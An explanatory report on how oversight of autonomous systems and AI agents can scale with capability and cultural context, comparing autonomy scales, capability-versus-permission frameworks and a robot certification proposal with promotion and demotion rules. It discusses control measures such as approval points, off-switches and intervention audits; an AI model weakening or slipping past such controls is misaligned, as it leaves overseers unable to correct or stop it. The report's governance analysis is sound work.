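# Governing autonomous systems by capability level and cultural context

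## What does it mean for oversight to adapt to capability and to culture?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. *Trusted Autonomy* (2017), an article in a magazine of the engineering association IEEE, defines autonomy as a machine's ability to do all or part of a task with no human intervention or substantially less of it. People usually remain involved, and when the result of a task depends on both people and machines, the two together form a human-machine system. Oversight means the checks by which people or institutions approve, watch, correct or stop a system. Lawmakers, standards bodies and the organisations that use these systems have to decide how much oversight to require. The decision is harder because the machines' abilities change, sometimes within months, and because societies differ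 in what they want from them.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a software agent that manages a research group leader's correspondence. It handles dozens of items an hour, sorting her messages, drafting routine replies, scheduling meetings, declining minor requests and passing the rest to her. A care robot in a nursing home might help a resident out of bed and bring medicine. How well the lift goes depends on the resident's strength and on what the nurse has told the robot, so robot, resident and nurse together form a human-machine system. An automated car may drive itself on the motorway and return control to the driver at the exit.

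In each case, what the system can do differs from what its owner lets it do. The correspondence agent may be able to send letters but have permission only to draft them. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of software agents built on large language models, treats autonomy as a setting in the software around the model, which an organisation can adjust for each task and each tool. A system's capability level is a graded description of what it is technically able to do. Its permitted autonomy is how much it may do without human approval in a given context. Much of the argument over governance is about how closely permitted autonomy should follow capability level.

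### Three ways to oversee a machine

A person can oversee a system by approving each action before it happens (usually called "human in the loop") or by watching it and stepping in when something goes wrong (usually called "human on the loop"). A person can also set limits in advance and let the system work inside them. Many writers call this "human over the loop", and the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* have a related category, "human-in-command".

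*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a better way to distinguish these forms of oversight than the loops do, which is to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Under approval, nothing happens, because the person must approve every action. Under monitoring, the system carries on unless the person redirects or stops it. Someone who sets limits in advance need not be present when the system acts. According to the paper, setting limits in this way differs from ordinary engineering because the person keeps coming back to inspect what the system did and revise the limits for the next round.

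One car can combine all of these forms of oversight, as Baum and Laux show. It may wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, which is approval. It may choose a route around traffic but let the driver override it, which is monitoring. Emergency braking happens too fast for either, but if the driver or operator can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand, a person has still shaped what the car does. So the question of whether a human is in the loop has an answer only for a particular kind of decision, not for the car as a whole.

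Approval, monitoring and limits set in advance each have a weakness. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, which becomes rubber-stamping when there are many decisions. Monitoring becomes less reliable as vigilance fades. Preset limits work at any volume, but harm to an individual is discovered late. The paper proposes layering the three by stakes, reserving approval for decisions above a certain value or involving vulnerable people.

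The first two modes work least well for software agents. Approving every letter would save the research leader little work over writing them herself, and if she looked only at monthly patterns, she would miss a single reply that disclosed a colleague's unpublished results. Baum, Kiener and colleagues therefore want her to write down beforehand the rules, values and constraints the agent must work within, and when it must stop and ask. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also starts from the problem that people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions. Its companion report on agents therefore recommends human decisions at chosen points, depending on how risky and reversible the action is.

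Baum and Laux add that a person in one of these positions provides oversight only if they have the information, ability and authority to make a difference. For example, a nurse who must press a button before each lift but cannot see the resident is not overseeing the lift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes oversight as a cycle of monitoring, judging the risk, deciding and intervening, and this cycle can run at several levels at once. A radiologist who spots a wrong reading by a diagnostic program can override it and also report the pattern to the developer, who can address the cause.

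### Where the idea of levels came from

The practice of grading autonomy began with research on undersea vehicles. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control submersibles and their mechanical arms. It included a ten-level scale, ranging from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting while ignoring the human. The levels in between differ in who proposes an action, who decides on it and who is told afterwards. In the version that later researchers used, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux point out that a distracted operator therefore delays the action at level 5 but lets it through at level 6.

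A single ladder also cannot show that machines may take over some parts of a job and not others. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and gave each part its own level of automation. The correspondence agent might rank high on sorting messages and low on sending them. The three researchers also insisted that automation changes people's work rather than simply removing some of it. Someone who now checks letters instead of writing them, for example, can make different mistakes.

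The best-known scale today is for cars. SAE International, an association of engineers, first issued it in 2014 under the number J3016. The current text is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It has six levels:

- At Level 0 the human drives.
- At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed.
- At Level 2 it handles both while the driver supervises.
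- At Level 3 it does all the driving, but a person must take over on request.
- At Level 4 it can also bring the car to a safe state by itself, within set conditions such as a particular part of a city.
- At Level 5 it can drive wherever a typically skilled human reasonably could.

SAE levels record the division of roles between driver and system that the manufacturer intended, not how good the car is. SAE International describes the levels as "assigned, rather than measured", and no set of tests can conclusively establish one. A Level 4 system is not better or safer than a Level 3 system just because its level is higher. If the person behind the wheel of a Level 3 car falls asleep, the car remains Level 3 and the sleeper remains responsible for taking over. Similarly, a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver sits in front, ready to brake. The prototype is designed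 for high automation, but its permitted autonomy is low for now, a distinction that public debate tends to miss.

These scales therefore describe who is supposed to do what. They leave out how reliably the system performs, how much damage a failure would do, and what the people nearby would accept. They also include little about handovers between human and system. *Toward AI standardization* (2025) notes that J3016 specifies who is responsible for driving but not how car and driver should work together as control passes from one to the other. If a regulator assigned duties by level alone, those duties would depend on what the manufacturer says it intends the system to do.

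Scales for AI agents use the same approach. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which classifies agents that companies build for their own use, adopts five levels named after the user's role, from "operator", who directs every action, to "observer", who can only watch. It also requires stricter controls at the higher levels, whereas SAE International deliberately kept its levels descriptive.

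### Differences between systems, between societies and over time

Oversight can adapt to capability by treating systems differently, usually by sorting them into tiers that each carry their own duties. A system moves into a stricter tier when a measured value reaches a set threshold.

Adapting oversight to culture means governing the same system differently in different places. Cultural context covers the values, customs, institutions and expectations of the people a system works among. Suppose two countries buy the same care robot. In one, custom gives adult children a large say in a parent's care, while in the other the resident alone decides. The robot's capability and the danger if it lifts someone badly are the same in both countries, but they may reasonably disagree about whom it should ask for permission.

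A rule that varies in either of these ways can be fixed or adaptive. A fixed rule stays the same until a legislator or regulator decides to amend it. An adaptive rule states in advance when, by whom and on what evidence it will be revised. A tiered rule can be fixed, although it is easy to mistake for an adaptive one because it applies different requirements to different systems.

A health ministry might sort care robots by the weight they can lift. Robots that lift less than 5 kilograms have no special requirements, those that lift between 5 and 50 need a trained person in the building, and those that lift more than 50 need a nurse's approval for every lift. If a manufacturer strengthens its robot's arm from 40 kilograms to 60, the robot moves into the strictest tier, but the rule itself stays the same. Even if injury records later show that most accidents involve small robots, the thresholds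 won't change until the ministry reviews them. The rule would become adaptive if it also required the safety inspectorate to recalculate both thresholds every two years from reported injuries. A rule without tiers could include the same kind of requirement.

Real laws can be partly static and partly adaptive. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 51(3) empowers the European Commission to amend this threshold as technology develops, although Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, cite it as an example of static rule-making and mistakenly write that the Act has no provision for updating it. The article specifies who may act and on what grounds, but it sets no timetable and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. This makes the threshold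 less adaptive than the care-robot rule with its two-year recalculation.

### Why regulators want rules that can change

The most common reason for adapting oversight is speed. New applications often begin to affect society before suitable rules are in place, which scholars of regulation call the "pacing problem". Reuel and Undheim's most detailed example is the AI Act. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, with tiers that sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. ChatGPT appeared in 2022, during negotiations, and the models behind it did not clearly fit any tier because they could serve almost any use. Lawmakers added separate provisions for them, and the European Parliament approved the text in March 2024. Reuel and Undheim argue that if such models had taken off after enactment, the Act might have been largely ineffective against them. A less gloomy reading is that the legislators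 did respond, though they could do so easily only because they were still negotiating the Act.

Rules also need to adapt because the people who first write them for a technology have little evidence about which harms will matter and which duties will prevent them. Reuel and Undheim call it an open question which measures work for generative AI, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that capabilities and deployment are growing faster than the ability to measure and manage the risks. Even a legislature that amended its rules every month would be guessing unless someone collected results between amendments. The definition of an adaptive rule therefore includes evidence as well as dates.

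Adaptive oversight gives up some of the legal stability that lets firms plan and citizens know where they stand. Reuel and Undheim, who favour this approach, list regulatory uncertainty among its risks. Another risk is capture, where the regulated industry comes to steer its regulator, since each scheduled revision gives the industry a new chance to try.

According to an article on the site of 28digital, a European innovation organisation, culture now changes more slowly than technology, so societies are less prepared than they used to be for the ethical questions that new machines raise. If so, a regulator who wants to follow local expectations may find that people have not formed any yet.

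### Early work at IEEE

Engineers at IEEE took up capability and culture together in the late 2010s. In February 2017, IEEE's Future Directions Committee launched its Symbiotic Autonomous Systems initiative to study machines and people that adapt to one another. *Symbiotic Autonomous Systems White Paper II* (Dambrot, de Kerchove and colleagues, 2018) identifies three features of these machines, namely their degree of autonomy, their capacity to learn and evolve, and their interaction with humans. The second makes regulation difficult, because a system that learns after its release may not stay in the tier where it started. The white paper also raises the more serious question of whether such a system could change its own goals as it gathers experience. It is mainly a technology roadmap reaching decades ahead, though it invites regulatory and sociocultural contributions and has a chapter on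 legal issues.

A parallel IEEE project on ethics gave culture a larger place. The first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* was a discussion document, open for public comment until March 2017, on how to align autonomous systems with moral values. The later *Ethically Aligned Design, First Edition* offers guidance for standards, certification and legislation. Under IEEE's guidance on norms, designers should first identify the norms of the specific community in which a system will work, and treat universal human rights as a limit on which norms they build in. According to the guidance, a self-driving car and a healthcare robot may need very different norms even within one community, so a system's purpose matters as well as its location. Designers should also keep checking those norms for as long as the system is in use, because a community's expectations can change.

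## How do proposed frameworks decide how much autonomy a system may have?

An organisation that wants to use an AI agent needs a procedure for deciding what the agent may do, based on what it knows about the agent. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe one from the oil company ExxonMobil. The company had spent two years reviewing its AI projects with risk questionnaires and trained advisers. That worked for ordinary machine learning and generative AI, but reviewers had no agreed way to decide how freely an agent may act. The new procedure borrows from how companies treat their staff, where an engineer who is fully able to do a job alone may still need a manager's approval first.

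### Capability as an upper limit

Zheng and colleagues give each system a capability level, from C1 to C5, and an "allowed autonomy level", from A1 to A5. The allowed level should never exceed the accountability the organisation is prepared to accept.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning, and returns a result when called | Carries out one bounded task each time a person calls it |
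| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Recommends, while people take every action |
| 3 | Plans, uses software tools and completes tasks that people define | Acts through a multi-step workflow under supervision; actions need approval, a way to undo them or some other safeguard |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of single steps; some actions may be irreversible |
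| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitoring and adapting as it goes | Makes and executes decisions within policies that people authorised beforehand |

A2 is the higher of the two lowest permissions, even though an A2 system only gives advice and an A1 system carries out a task. This is because bad advice can affect a person's own decisions, whereas an error at A1 stays within one call, and the person who made the call can correct it.

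Capability grades depend on observable behaviour, because a grade tied to a particular model or benchmark would soon be out of date. For example, a program that forecasts a market with a single statistical model is C1, while an agent that also uses market sentiment and reasons over the company's internal knowledge is C2.

Reviewers grade capability first, and the grade sets the highest permission they can consider. A C1 system can have at most A1, a C2 system at most A2, and so on up the scale, but a high grade doesn't guarantee a high permission. Reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the system could do, whether people could reverse its actions, and who would answer for them. If the risk is too high, they step down a level and ask again, stopping at A1. If even A1 is too risky, which Zheng and colleagues expect to be rare, the company has to redesign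 the system before deploying it.

In one of ExxonMobil's two worked examples, a system repairs gaps in sensor data from drilling sites. An employee can tell it to find and fix the gaps. A supervising agent then calls one agent to locate them, another to work out the cause from job logs, and a third to start a "backfill" job that restores the missing data. Each of these agents is C3 by itself, but reviewers have to grade the combination, which is C4 because it breaks a goal into steps and coordinates several agents to reach it. It does not reach C5 because it does not continuously monitor and adapt itself.

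The upper limit is therefore A4, at which nobody would approve individual backfill jobs. A badly chosen job could corrupt data that depends on it or introduce errors that nobody notices. ExxonMobil was unwilling to accept that risk on a platform its operations rely on, so it runs the system at A3, where a supervisor approves consequential actions and can reverse them. A3 was acceptable because staff can check the repaired data against an independent record, each agent reasons in only a few steps, and bad repairs can be undone if the supervisor notices them. The company could also have chosen A2, where the agent recommends repairs and staff carry them out.

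The other example is a system that helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year from oil and gas operations. It is C3 but runs at A2. There is no independent record to check its conclusions against, and wrongly sized equipment is hard to correct once it is down a well. Both systems run one level below their limit. Zheng and colleagues say a system may run at its limit where the organisation understands the risks and manages them well. Two examples chosen by the procedure's designers cannot show how often reviewers would allow that.

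The hardest part is judging whether the risk is acceptable, which the procedure leaves to each organisation's existing risk assessment. Two companies could follow the steps correctly and still reach different answers about the same agent. Zheng and colleagues plan to study how much these judgements vary. They say the two deployments demonstrate that the framework manages risk effectively, but they do not report error rates or incidents, or compare the same system at different levels.

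Other recent proposals also separate capability from permission. Under *ARC* (2026), a scheme for robots, a machine able to run a warehouse alone is not automatically allowed to work alone in a care home. However, the same label can mean different things in different frameworks. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses a scale from A0 to A4, on which an A3 system takes consequential actions by itself within set bounds. That is closer to ExxonMobil's A4 than to its A3, so a buyer comparing two "A3" agents needs to know which scale each supplier used.

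### Autonomy as the user's role

Earlier scales tended to treat autonomy as growing with capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, cites a 2023 proposal by Morris and colleagues in which systems reach higher levels of autonomy as general AI capabilities advance. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue instead that the developer decides how much autonomy an agent has. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the involvement of its user, which may be a person or another agent.

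In one example, a user asks an agent for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The model, the tools and the computer stay the same, and only the user's role varies. The example is meant to show that the choice of autonomy level is open.

- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on request.
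- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. User and agent share a plan and divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work but asks for expertise and preferences. The user can request changes but may have no means of taking over.
- At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent turns to the user only when it cannot continue alone, for instance because it needs a password or consent for a consequential action.
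- At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch but has no other influence.

The developer must provide controls at each level. Level 2 needs a way to hand control back and forth, Level 4 needs settings for when the agent must seek approval, and Level 5 needs an off-switch.

Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from "agency", the capacity to form an intention and act on it. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs calculations in the background all day with nobody watching. Such an agent is hard to fit into ExxonMobil's scheme, which would limit a system with so little ability to A1 and require a person to call it each time. The same limit would rule out an automatic emergency brake. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tight scope,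 but their table still caps its autonomy. The cap makes sense for open-ended work, where a system that plans badly should not act on its own plans. For a narrow device, it is more useful to ask how much harm it could do with its few abilities.

Zheng and colleagues reasonably object in turn that the five roles describe what each level involves but include no procedure for choosing among them or for working out what could go wrong at each. Feng and colleagues offer only pointers, suggesting Level 1 for high-stakes work by experts and Level 4 for tasks with many small decisions where mistakes do little harm. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, except perhaps in closed test environments and in work so complex that human intervention makes the result worse.

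One proposal would enforce autonomy limits through an "autonomy certificate" issued by a government institute, non-profit or company independent of the developer. The developer submits a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier then runs its own private tests. If the agent passes, the certificate sets the maximum level at which it may operate with its current model, tools and environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. For example, an agent that gains a tool for altering a database would have to go through the process again, though a minor update might get a quicker review.

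Certifiers would need a way to measure autonomy, but ordinary benchmarks measure only whether an agent completes its tasks. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user is available to help. The agent first attempts the tasks alone and counts as Level 5 if it reaches a set success rate. If it fails, the user answers its requests for approval, as at Level 4, and gives more help in each round after that until the agent succeeds. The certifier assigns a level based on how much help the agent needed.

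This test can fail to distinguish restraint from incompetence. One agent may fail the first round because its developer made it wait for approval, and another because it acted without asking and got the task wrong. The second agent might then be assigned a lower autonomy level once someone helps it, although nothing in its design makes it wait. A certificate meant to guarantee that an agent stays at or below a given level would require a further check on what the agent does when no one helps it.

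The approach exposes a weakness in some AI companies' safety policies, which set thresholds based on whether a model can complete a dangerous task autonomously. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once a user clicks "approve" carries much the same risk as one that needs no approval.

Others have used this scale more than any other discussed here. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which is unrelated to the robot proposal of the same name, uses the five levels in a risk score. It rates Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium and 5 as high, and combines this with twelve other ratings, such as data sensitivity and reversibility. Level 5 autonomy or a top score on any of the twelve puts the agent in the strictest tier, so low ratings elsewhere cannot offset a serious danger. TrustX uses the autonomy an agent already has to help set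 its risk tier and hence its controls, whereas ExxonMobil uses risk to determine how much autonomy the agent gets.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 widely used agents. Chat assistants mostly fell between Levels 1 and 3, and browser agents at Level 4 or 5. Many products had no single level. A business platform might be at Level 1 or 2 while an employee sets up an agent, and anywhere from Level 3 to Level 5 once that agent runs in response to incoming emails. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4 depending on the task. Four of the 30 products ran autonomously but had no documented way for a user to stop them, so according to their documentation they lacked the one control that Level 5 requires. The index relies on public documents rather than tests of the agents' behaviour, and Kevin Feng is an author of both the index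 and the framework it applies. The index shows that people can apply the labels to real products, but it does not show that the labels make anyone safer.

Users also set the level of autonomy. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which by default needs approval for each action but lets users switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted runs grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users were allowing its models less autonomy than the models could handle. The data come from one company's product, used mainly by programmers, and running time is a rough measure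 because a better model may finish sooner. Still, the data show that users can change how much they permit while the model stays the same. A certificate for such a product would therefore have to cover the loosest setting a user can choose.

### Authority, autonomy and accountability as moving quantities

A system's classification can also become outdated without anyone changing its settings. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Toward Adaptive Categories*, describe a diagnostic program that a hospital installs as an adviser. Doctors come to trust it and rarely override it, so in practice it now makes the decisions. Its official role is still only to recommend, and the hospital's accountability arrangements were designed for that role.

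Under a proposed approach called dimensional governance, organisations would continuously track three quantities. Decision authority is the share of real decision-making that has passed to the machine. Process autonomy is how far the machine runs without human intervention. Accountability is how responsibility for the results is spread among the people and organisations involved. The approach builds on an earlier framework by Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*.

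Authority, process autonomy and accountability can change separately. A bank's fraud detector may run all day without supervision and still have little authority if it only flags payments for staff to review. If the bank lets it decline payments, its authority rises while its process autonomy stays the same, and it needs stronger safeguards. Engin and Hand describe a hypothetical emergency dispatch service in which all three change as the system develops. At first, dispatchers make the decisions and it is clear who is accountable for them. Later, the system acts in real time, and accountability is spread among dispatchers, developers and city managers.

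Certain points along the way call for a different kind of oversight:

- When people can no longer check every output, they should audit samples and handle exceptions.
- When they can no longer follow how the system reaches its results, they should test the results themselves.
- When the system moves from informing decisions to making them, people need stronger powers to override it and formal rules on who is accountable.
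- When many systems interact, someone has to monitor the whole network, because checks on each system alone can miss what they do together.

Engin and Hand's approach still allows categories. They compare it to body mass index, a continuous measure on which doctors set cut-offs at 25 and 30, and to credit scoring, where lenders move the cut-off for a loan as the economy changes. The tiers of the EU's AI Act could stay as a baseline, with continuous tracking inside each tier. They also warn against moving the cut-offs too often. In statistics, an overly rigid model misses real patterns and an overly flexible one responds to noise, and they expect rules to have the same problems.

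The comparison with body mass index is limited because decision authority, unlike height and weight, has no units. Engin and Hand acknowledge that placing a system on each dimension, and doing so in a standard way, is still unsolved. Their most concrete suggestion is that hospitals audit how often doctors override a program. A falling rate is ambiguous, however, because the doctors may have stopped paying attention, or the program may have improved, leaving less to correct. To tell these apart, the hospital would have to check the accuracy of recommendations that nobody challenged.

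*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) treats the amount of authority an organisation delegates as a quantity to optimise, based mainly on externally validated evidence rather than the system's own statements of confidence. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose "agentic profiles" that grade an agent's autonomy, efficacy, generality and the complexity of its goals. These profiles mostly describe the agent, so in the hospital example the program's profile could stay the same while the doctors' reliance on the program grew.

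### Classification by a system's place in human life

Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, think that regulators should first decide what kind of entity a system is, based on how deeply it is integrated into four areas of life: cyber (computation, memory and decisions without human review), physical (movement and handling of objects), social (relationships with people) and thinking (goals, planning and learning). A system can be present in an area and still have low integration there. A robot arm bolted to one spot, for example, is a physical object but cannot move around by itself.

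The classification has three tiers. "Confined Actors", such as factory arms and recommendation algorithms, are moderately or deeply integrated in one or two dimensions and have little social involvement. Ning and Ding propose a stricter version of ordinary product liability for them. "Socially-Aware Interactors", such as companion robots and AI tutors, are at least moderately integrated in three dimensions, which must include the social one. Their makers and operators would owe a duty of care to the people who come to depend on them. "CPST-Integrated Agents", named after the initials of the four dimensions, are deeply integrated in all four and pursue long-term goals. Most of the examples for this tier are future systems, such as an AI that runs a city's infrastructure.

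Classification takes four steps:

1. Assessors score each dimension as minimal, moderate or deep.
2. They give priority to the social score. A system that scores at least moderate there is a candidate for the middle tier whatever its other scores.
3. They compare the pattern of all four scores with the definitions of the tiers.
4. For borderline cases, the classifying authority holds a review with the manufacturer or operator and representatives of the people affected, who can appeal.

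Suppose a cleaning robot scores moderate on the cyber and physical dimensions and minimal on the other two, which makes it a Confined Actor. Its owner, who lives alone, begins to treat it as her main companion. Its social score rises to moderate and it enters the middle tier, though its hardware and software have not changed. Its capability on ExxonMobil's scale would stay the same.

A driverless lorry is harder to classify. It might score deep on the cyber and physical dimensions, moderate on thinking and minimal on social. That is one dimension too many for a Confined Actor and too little social involvement for the middle tier, so the lorry fits no category. Ning and Ding accept that the boundaries need to be defined more precisely, and that systems which rarely deal with people may need adapted criteria. The scheme currently works best for machines that people form relationships with,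 and gives little guidance on heavy vehicles that could kill someone.

A system's role can change after sale, so classifying it once is not enough. A major software update would trigger a reassessment, as would use beyond an initial period (for example, 12 months) or reports from users or others that people's relationships with the system had changed significantly. If the system moved to another tier, the manufacturer and operator would receive notice and a grace period to comply. The boundaries between the tiers themselves would stay fixed.

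Manufacturers would first assess their own products. Accredited auditors would then check the claims, partly by studying how people treat the system. A public regulator would keep a register and settle disputes. Ning and Ding propose the audits because a manufacturer could understate its product's social integration to avoid stricter duties. The scores have not been empirically validated, and the social score depends on subjective reports that may vary between assessors and cultures.

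The middle tier includes limited protections for the machine, such as a rule against arbitrary deactivation. These are meant to protect the person who depends on it, for instance when a manufacturer shuts down a companion robot for business reasons. Such a law would have to define "arbitrary" carefully, or it could delay an inspector who needs to switch off a dangerous robot.

For the top tier, Ning and Ding propose "qualified legal personhood", which would let a system enter into binding agreements, hold certain rights and bear duties. They cite the main objection, from Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, that legal personhood for machines invites "responsibility laundering", in which people could avoid blame because a machine is officially responsible. For example, a firm might let an agent sign a contract and, when the deal collapses, refer the other party to the agent, which owns nothing.

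Ning and Ding reply that they mean a functional status like a corporation's, with no claim about the machine's moral worth. The status is meant to clarify who bears which duties when a system is too independent to govern as a tool. The system's rights and duties would match the integration it has demonstrated, and authorities would keep them under review. This reply addresses the worry that machines would gain human rights better than it addresses the objection about accountability, because Ning and Ding themselves note that people have used corporate personhood to diffuse accountability. Being able to sue a machine helps an injured person only if the machine has money or insurance, or if the people behind it remain liable. The proposal doesn't settle these questions for the top tier, though it suggests trials of combined liability and insurance schemes for the middle tier.

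*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), by Soder and colleagues at the European think tank interface, proposes a simpler way to deal with agents that their users barely control, moving responsibility from users to developers as an agent's autonomy rises. The proposal follows the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act, which shifts liability from a car's occupant to the manufacturer or software developer above a certain level of autonomy. Someone with assets stays responsible, and no new kind of legal person is needed.

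### How the frameworks compare

Most of these frameworks are proposals with little or no outcome data. Of the four main designs, only ExxonMobil's is applied to systems in use at the organisation that developed it, and ExxonMobil does not report whether the chosen levels prevented any harm. Much of the surrounding literature also has little or no outcome data. For example, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, set out four stages from assisted to governed autonomy and illustrate them with a customer-service email agent, which they describe as neither a production deployment nor an empirical evaluation. For now, any choice between the designs therefore depends on how well their reasoning fits the system in question.

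| Framework | What it measures | Who decides | What changes a classification | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Technical capability, then the risk of a particular use | The organisation that uses the system | A new judgement about risk or the organisation's readiness, with no set timetable | Two applications in use at ExxonMobil; no outcome data |
| Feng and colleagues | How far the agent works without its user | The developer, with an outside certifier under the proposed scheme | A change to the model, tools or environment | Applied to 30 products and adopted in one risk-scoring tool; certificates are still a proposal |
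| Engin and Hand | Decision authority, process autonomy and accountability | Regulators set acceptable ranges and organisations monitor their own systems | Movement across a threshold | Illustrative examples only; no standard measures |
| Ning and Ding | Cyber, physical, social and thinking integration | The manufacturer first, then an accredited auditor and a regulator | A major update, long use, or reports of changed relationships | None; scores not validated |

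## How can a system earn more autonomy, and when should it lose it?

ExxonMobil's procedure gives an organisation a starting level for an agent. It does not specify how long the agent must work well before it may have more autonomy, or which failures should reduce its autonomy. *ARC* (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), the robotics proposal of September 2026, covers both. The proposal comes from Wybe Labs, a company in Norway and the United States. The company is promoting its own certification scheme, so it has a commercial interest in finding existing checks inadequate. Wybe Labs presents the proposal as something to test and criticise, and no standards body or regulator has adopted it.

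### One robot, one task and one site

Under the proposal, a robot goes through three layers of checks, starting with the AI model that controls it. ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, tests whether a model stays within physical safety limits, such as how much force a particular robot body may use. Wybe Labs suggests that a robot working near care-home residents should not start even a provisional trial until its model breaks these limits in fewer than 15% of test cases. On an earlier version of the benchmark, none of the leading models of 2025 got below 30%, though newer models have since replaced them.

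In the second layer, an independent body tests the whole robot on eight abilities, including planning, correcting its own mistakes and explaining its actions. In healthcare, safety counts double, and it includes recognising when not to act. If a resident asks for her insulin, for example, the robot should decline, call a nurse and record the request. A good average does not make up for a serious weakness. In Wybe Labs' invented example, a meal-delivery robot averages 857 points but scores 720 on coping with unfamiliar situations, below the 750 the reviewers require, so it may start work only under supervision.

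The third layer is the permission itself, which Wybe Labs calls a "grant". The site operator and a named responsible person issue it for one identified robot, one class of task and one site. It is this narrow because the people nearby and the supervisors differ from site to site. A good record in an institution does not count towards a grant for private homes.

Grants use a scale from A0, where a person controls the robot remotely, to A5, where it works without supervision or set limits. (These levels are not the same as ExxonMobil's.) At A2 the robot carries out tasks under supervision, and at A3 it can work for long periods unobserved under set conditions. No robot can currently earn A5, because Wybe Labs thinks the available evidence could not justify it. Other caps depend on how the robot touches people and how it learns:

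| Type of work or learning | Highest level |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance, such as helping someone stand | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical procedures | A1, as an instrument of health staff |
| Frozen software, or updates released only after checks | A4 |
| Learning on site | A3 |
| Learning shared across a fleet of robots | A2, unless each site controls its own updates |

When several caps apply to a robot, it must meet all of them. The care robot that lifts residents out of bed would stay at A2 no matter how many years it worked without an accident. The learning caps address a different danger, that a robot that keeps learning on site may behave differently after a month than it did in its tests.

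### Promotion and demotion

A grant begins as provisional and becomes "earned" through supervised work. For the meal-delivery robot to move from A2 to A3, Wybe Labs suggests these conditions:

- at least 400 supervised hours on this task at this site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those the robot's behaviour made necessary
- at least 98% correct fallback behaviour
- no unresolved incident as serious as a minor injury or a near miss

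"Fallback behaviour" is what the robot does when something unexpected happens. It should secure whatever it is holding, announce the problem, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. Ignoring these steps counts against the robot even if the problem goes away by luck.

A robot that no longer meets the conditions of its grant automatically drops one level. This is sensible because a care home that relies on its robot has a reason to delay demoting it. A minor injury or near miss suspends the grant, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. Wybe Labs also describes a grant that has dropped a level as "suspended", but doesn't specify whether the robot keeps working at the lower level or stops.

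The intervention count can also be wrong. Staff decide whether the robot or something else caused an intervention, and their employer may want the robot promoted. A low count may also reflect inattention, as with the doctors who rarely override a diagnostic program, so someone independent would need to review a sample of the hours without interventions.

### What 400 hours can prove

Even an honest record may be too short. The following calculation, which is this report's own and not from *ARC*, assumes that interventions occur independently and at a constant rate.

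If a robot needs an average of *r* interventions per 100 hours, it will average 4*r* in 400 hours, and the chance that it needs none is e^(−4*r*). That chance is 5% when *r* is about 0.75. So at 95% confidence, a robot that runs for 400 hours without an intervention could still have a true rate of about 0.75 per 100 hours, three times the permitted rate. To show at the same confidence level that its rate is no higher than 0.25, it would need to run for about 1,200 hours without an intervention.

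Wybe Labs' condition is weaker than a clean record, because 0.25 per 100 hours permits one intervention in 400 hours. The chance of passing depends on the robot's true rate:

| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of at most one in 400 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 94% |
| 0.25 (the permitted rate) | 74% |
| 0.50 | 41% |
| 1.00 | 9% |

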